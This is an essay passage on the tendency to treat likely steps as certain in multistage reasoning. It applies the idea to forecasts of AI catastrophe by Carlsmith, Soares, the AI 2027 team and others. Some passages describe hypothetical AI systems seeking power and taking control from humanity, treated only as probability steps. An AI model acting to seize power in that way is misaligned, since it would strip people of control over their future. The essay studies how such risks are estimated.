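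In the snail experiments, people did use the less likely explanation when they had all the figures, including that "occasionally" meant about 20% of the time and "usually" about 80%. Changing bacteria from occasional to usual under B then raised their estimates by 14 points, compared with 21 points for the full sum. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the numbers made people treat the question as a mathematics problem. But the soldiers in the Army's experiments also had all the figures and still made large errors.

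Ross and Murphy found that people also pay more attention to a less likely category when the feature they have to predict is associated with it. Asking whether the distant animal smells, for example, would make an observer think of the skunk. People may also consider several categories more often when the categories are threatening, a finding for which Johnson and Hill cite Zhu and Murphy's *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction* (2013). Murphy and colleagues mention evidence that experts are less prone to the error, but only within their own field.

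Patients are often like the participants who were simply told the probabilities, because a doctor lists the possible diagnoses for them. Murphy and colleagues propose, but did not test, teaching patients about each condition first, then asking them in a later session to write down the conditions and likely outcomes themselves before choosing a treatment.

### Why people do it

The psychologist Jonathan Evans proposed a general "singularity principle", which is that people consider one possibility at a time unless something prompts them to consider more. Murphy and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle from Keith Stanovich. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? More than 80% of the people Stanovich tested said there was no way to tell. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is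 looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. This is easy to work out once both possibilities are considered, so the difficulty must be in thinking to consider them.

Murphy and colleagues explain their results by working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. They propose that people use whatever categories are in working memory when they make the prediction. Working out a child's probability keeps that child in mind, whereas someone who only reads the figures can pick the more likely child and forget the other. This would also explain why people relied on a child they had just given a 2% chance. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because many people preferred to rely on one child even with the combined reasoning written out in front of them.

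Johnson and colleagues (2020) attribute digitization to the difficulty of imagining what would happen in several hypothetical worlds. The number of worlds grows quickly, and a chain of ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible paths. Johnson and Hill argue that someone who can follow only one path does best to follow the likeliest, which makes the strategy a sensible response to limited ability. That defence is weaker when each stage depends only on the one before, because a person can then work out the probabilities for one stage, carry them to the next and forget the earlier ones, without imagining all 1,024 paths.

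Another defence of commitment is that it keeps a person's conclusions consistent. Someone who predicts both that Brazil will win the World Cup and that a European team will win it sounds confused, even though each prediction is the best answer to its own question. Assuming a Brazilian victory throughout avoids the contradiction. This helps people who have to give plain answers or agree on a plan. It has no advantage over the full sum for someone who can answer in probabilities, because a 20% chance for Brazil and a 60% chance for Europe do not conflict.

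This kind of consistency can also make a mistaken belief harder to correct. Dewitt and colleagues point out that someone who assumes the more accurate test is right whenever two tests disagree will then rate that test as even more accurate. The next disagreement will seem easier to settle, although the person has not learned which test was right in any of these cases.

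## What the finding means for multi-step estimates of AI risk

People who argue about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe often reason through a series of uncertain steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave each step a probability, so readers can work out how the best-guess strategy would affect the argument. Carlsmith considered AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Such systems might try to take control from people if they had goals their makers did not intend. Carlsmith asked how likely this was to lead, by 2070, to an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

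Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
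| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

This is a conjunctive estimate, which multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all occur. Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Both figures are imprecise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the 2021 estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

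Someone using the best-guess strategy on the same probabilities would accept the first two steps, decide that safe systems will probably not be much harder to build, and conclude that there is no risk. If new evidence raised both of the 40% steps to 55%, the product would rise from 5% to about 10%, but the best-guess estimate would jump from 0 to 95%, because every step would then be more likely than not.

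The strategy can also make an argument look much stronger than it is. If five steps each have a probability of 80%, the chance that all five happen is 33%. Someone who treats the first four as certain will answer 80%, and someone who treats the fifth as certain too will simply expect the outcome to happen.

### Do long arguments make people too confident?

A critic of AI-risk arguments might use the experiments on multistage inference like this:

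1. The case for expecting a catastrophe depends on a chain of uncertain steps.
2. People who reason through such a chain treat the likely steps as certain.
3. Treating likely steps as certain makes people too confident in the conclusion.
4. Therefore, people who find the case convincing are too confident in it.

Carlsmith's argument is a chain of steps, although other people who worry about AI think that many separate routes lead to disaster. It is less clear that people treat the steps as certain. Many participants in the experiments did, but some did not. Carlsmith did not either, because he multiplied by probabilities such as 65% and 40%, which carries the doubt about each step into the final estimate. The error is more likely in a conversation or an essay, when someone argues that an event will probably happen and then discusses what would follow without mentioning the "probably" again.

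Even when people treat likely steps as certain, they become too confident in a catastrophe only if the likelier answer at each step points towards one. With Carlsmith's numbers, the shortcut makes people too confident that there will be no catastrophe. Someone who thinks developers will probably make their systems safe, and therefore stops worrying, makes the same mistake as someone who thinks they will probably fail and regards disaster as certain. The critic's argument therefore gives no reason to think that believers in AI risk are more prone to the error than sceptics.

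No study appears to have directly tested whether people use the best-guess strategy when they forecast AI. The experiments involved urns, snails and children's drawings, and the experimenters could calculate the correct answers. An AI forecaster has no agreed probabilities to work with, but may have thought about the question for years.

A different error could also make a long argument too convincing. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of several such events. People judged the probability of the combination to be too close to the probability of its parts, so they overestimated the chance that all the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

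People can make this error even when they accept that every step is uncertain. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, they might put the chance of all five happening at 60% instead of 33%. They would also underestimate a danger with many sources. If there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one leads there is 40%, which may seem far too high to someone thinking about 5% risks.

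Carlsmith's six steps would help to tell the two errors apart. An experimenter could give people the six probabilities and ask them to estimate the overall risk without a calculator. People who stop at the first unlikely step will put it near zero, whereas people with Bar-Hillel's bias will put it well above 5%.

### AI 2027

Best-guess reasoning may also appear in scenarios, because a story has to choose one event at each point and continue from it. The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over programming and then AI research.

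If a scenario contains ten developments, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole scenario has an 11% chance of coming true. It may not be the most likely scenario, either. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of leaving AI companies alone and a 40% chance of regulating them. If it leaves them alone, one of three equally likely outcomes follows. If it regulates them, one outcome has a 90% chance. A writer who picks the most likely event at each step will have the government leave the companies alone and end up with a scenario that has a 20% probability, while the most likely scenario with regulation has a 36% probability.

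None of this would surprise the scenario's writers. Kokotajlo introduced it by saying the team was "highly uncertain" and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". The year in its title was also earlier than some of the team's own forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, had a median forecast of 2030 for an AI that could do all of a top company's programming, meaning Lifland thought it was as likely to arrive before then as after.

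The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that studied the original models. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Because some newspapers had badly misreported the earlier changes, the group published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

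Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, compared the scenario with events up to August 2026. They judged that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. The section on early 2026, on the automation of coding, had been accurate, and the gap between Chinese and American models was close to what they had predicted. But China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario, and AI companies' security was weaker than predicted. A reader who had treated the merger as certain when predicting how the United States would respond would have relied on something that apparently did not happen.

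Kokotajlo uses the scenario differently. He writes down a detailed path, waits, checks whether events are following it, and then adjusts the speed. This can work even if many of the details are wrong. There is some evidence that he is good at writing such paths. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who didn't know the date of his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, might take it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. But people remember successful scenarios more readily than failed ones, so one success is weak evidence for the method.

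Lifland and colleagues estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive in three ways: from the length of the programming tasks that AI can do, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. They take a weighted average of the results instead of using only their favourite method, the one based on programmers' speed. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already doubles programmers' speed, that the gain doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. If so, the Automated Coder will arrive in about 21 months, around May 2028. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three themselves and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that fitted what they already believed.

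### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps avoids the best-guess error, but it can give an answer that is too low. Suppose event A has a probability of 0.6, and a catastrophe has a probability of 0.3 if A happens and 0.1 if it does not. The single-path product is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. But the catastrophe can also happen without A, which adds 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the correct answer is 0.22. The single-path product is correct only when every step is necessary, because the other paths then have a probability of zero.

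Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a wider objection to such estimates in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which discusses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which made his chance of winning about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

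Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that make multi-step estimates too low. People forget to ask how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, or they underestimate how much those earlier steps would change their minds. They overlook other routes to the outcome. They also avoid very high probabilities because these sound overconfident, so adding more steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

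The first mistake can have a large effect when one hidden fact influences every step. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of three stages, and a weak one has a 10% chance. Before the contest, the candidate's overall chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%. Multiplying gives this answer only if the forecaster recognizes that a candidate who has passed the first stage is probably strong, and so raises the chance of passing the second to 82% and the third to 89%.

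Silver's forecast is weaker evidence for the fallacy than it may seem. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and by March the markets reflected months of news beyond the fact that Trump had passed four stages. Several people who replied to Yudkowsky objected to calling the method a fallacy, since it works if the conditional probabilities are right. One recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used it all the time.

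Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's list of about 30 things that could go wrong with cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman accepted that Yudkowsky had described a way to get predictions wrong. But he had already built a second version of his model without the steps that were very likely to succeed, and people in the discussion disagreed about whether even the first version contained the mistakes Yudkowsky described.

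Carlsmith anticipated these worries. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, which makes 5% a lower bound, and suggested adding one or two percentage points for the missing routes. But stating an argument in fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20%, and again got about 5%.

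In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suspects that the number of steps largely determined Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Soares points out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, which gives 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. If Soares's suspicion were right, cutting the steps from six to three should have raised the estimate substantially, but it did not. This is only modest evidence in Carlsmith's favour, because Carlsmith already had the first answer in mind and was trying to be consistent.

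Soares's estimates for the three steps were 85, 95 and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares's quick guesses for the six steps gave 69%, so adding steps lowered the answer, but by much less than the gap between Soares and Carlsmith. Most of that gap comes from their different beliefs about AI. In the three-step version, Carlsmith put the chance that safe systems will be much harder to build at 35%, and Soares put it at 95%.

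A reader who can't tell whether Carlsmith or Soares is right faces another multistage inference. If the reader thinks there is an 80% chance that Carlsmith's estimate is about right and a 20% chance that Soares's is, the reader's estimate of the risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 77%, or about 19%. Using only the more believable estimate would give 5%.

### What has to go right

Soares also thinks that Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the wrong events. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) argues that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with broadly human-level abilities.) Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The leading organisation must have time to make its system safe, be able to tell real solutions from false ones, and avoid leaking the technology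 to less careful rivals. Failure at any of these points could be enough to cause disaster, and Soares puts the chance of disaster above 90%.

This argument could involve the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. In the comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares gave an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%), and researchers are competent and careful (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, since a less competent group could still solve an easy problem. Leaving out such routes makes survival look too unlikely, which is the same error as underestimating the chance of disaster by leaving out routes to it.

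Soares accepts part of this, agreeing that a society able to meet one requirement is more likely to meet the others, and that a very good technical solution might make up for bad management. Soares remains pessimistic mainly because of doubts about society's general competence, citing the response to Covid-19. A reader called titotal objected that the list also assumes that an early AI that turned against people would defeat them. If people could contain such a system, a failure would not have to be fatal, and not all the requirements would be necessary.

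Carlsmith and Soares agree that some outcomes depend on a long chain of events and others do not. Carlsmith gives the example of being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, where multiplying the probabilities would not be a fallacy. In the AI argument, Carlsmith thinks the steps leave out few routes to AI taking control, because almost any such scenario includes enormous damage and people losing power. The most likely exceptions are that someone builds a dangerous system without strong incentives, or that safe systems are easy to build and people still fail to build them. Carlsmith doubts that such cases account for more than half the risk, and if they accounted for exactly half, a 5% risk estimate would become 10%.

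### Transformative AGI by 2043

The most extreme example of a low estimate from many steps is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4%. The contest's judges had given estimates of about 10% to 45%.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
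| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| Depressions do not prevent it | 95% |

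Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition explains much of the difference. It requires AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that is in use on a large scale. Self-driving vehicles that replaced every human driver would not be enough. The two acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but they argue that their steps are general enough to cover the main routes and that they estimated each step's probability given the earlier ones. For example, they gave war and regulation higher probabilities in a world where AGI is close.

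Recent forecasts are mostly about something easier to achieve. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's update, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He assumed that only technical difficulty slows AI down, and his figures don't cover robots or AI doing all the world's work. A high chance of automated programming by 2030 therefore does not contradict a low chance of what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were forecasting.

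It does cast doubt on their estimates for the software steps, but treating both steps as certain raises the overall estimate only from 0.4% to 1.7%. Ruling out wars, regulation and every other disruption as well raises it to 4.4%. The rest of the disagreement is about costs, robots and factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would quickly speed up progress in hardware. If it does, all three steps become more likely together. Giving each a 70% chance, while keeping the software steps certain and restoring the original risks of disruption, brings the estimate to 13%.

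Their result also can't replace the first step in Carlsmith's argument, because an AI system could be dangerous while costing far more than $25 an hour and without any robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves note that cost would hardly matter for an attack that an AI had to carry out only once.

### One argument as a full sum

The table redoes Carlsmith's three-step version and adds two routes that the product leaves out. The 20% and the probabilities of the three situations come from Carlsmith, while the 2% and 0.5% are illustrative figures for the added routes. In the first, safe systems are not much harder to build than unsafe ones, but people still lose control. In the second, nobody can build systems that fit Carlsmith's description, but less advanced ones cause a catastrophe anyway.

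| Situation by 2070 | Probability of the situation | Probability of catastrophe in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful systems are feasible, and safe ones are much harder to build | 0.65 × 0.35 = 22.75% | 20% | 4.55% |
| Powerful systems are feasible, and safe ones are not much harder to build | 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% | 2% | 0.85% |
| Such systems are not feasible | 35% | 0.5% | 0.18% |
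| Total | 100% | | 5.6% |

The single-path product is the first row alone, 4.55%. The second row is the most likely situation, so someone using the best-guess strategy would put the risk at 2%, less than half the full sum. Carlsmith allows one or two percentage points for other routes, which corresponds to a roughly 2 to 4% chance of catastrophe in the second row. A reader who thinks companies could easily blunder even when safe systems are within reach might put that chance at 10% instead, which would bring the total to about 9%, almost twice the single-path product.
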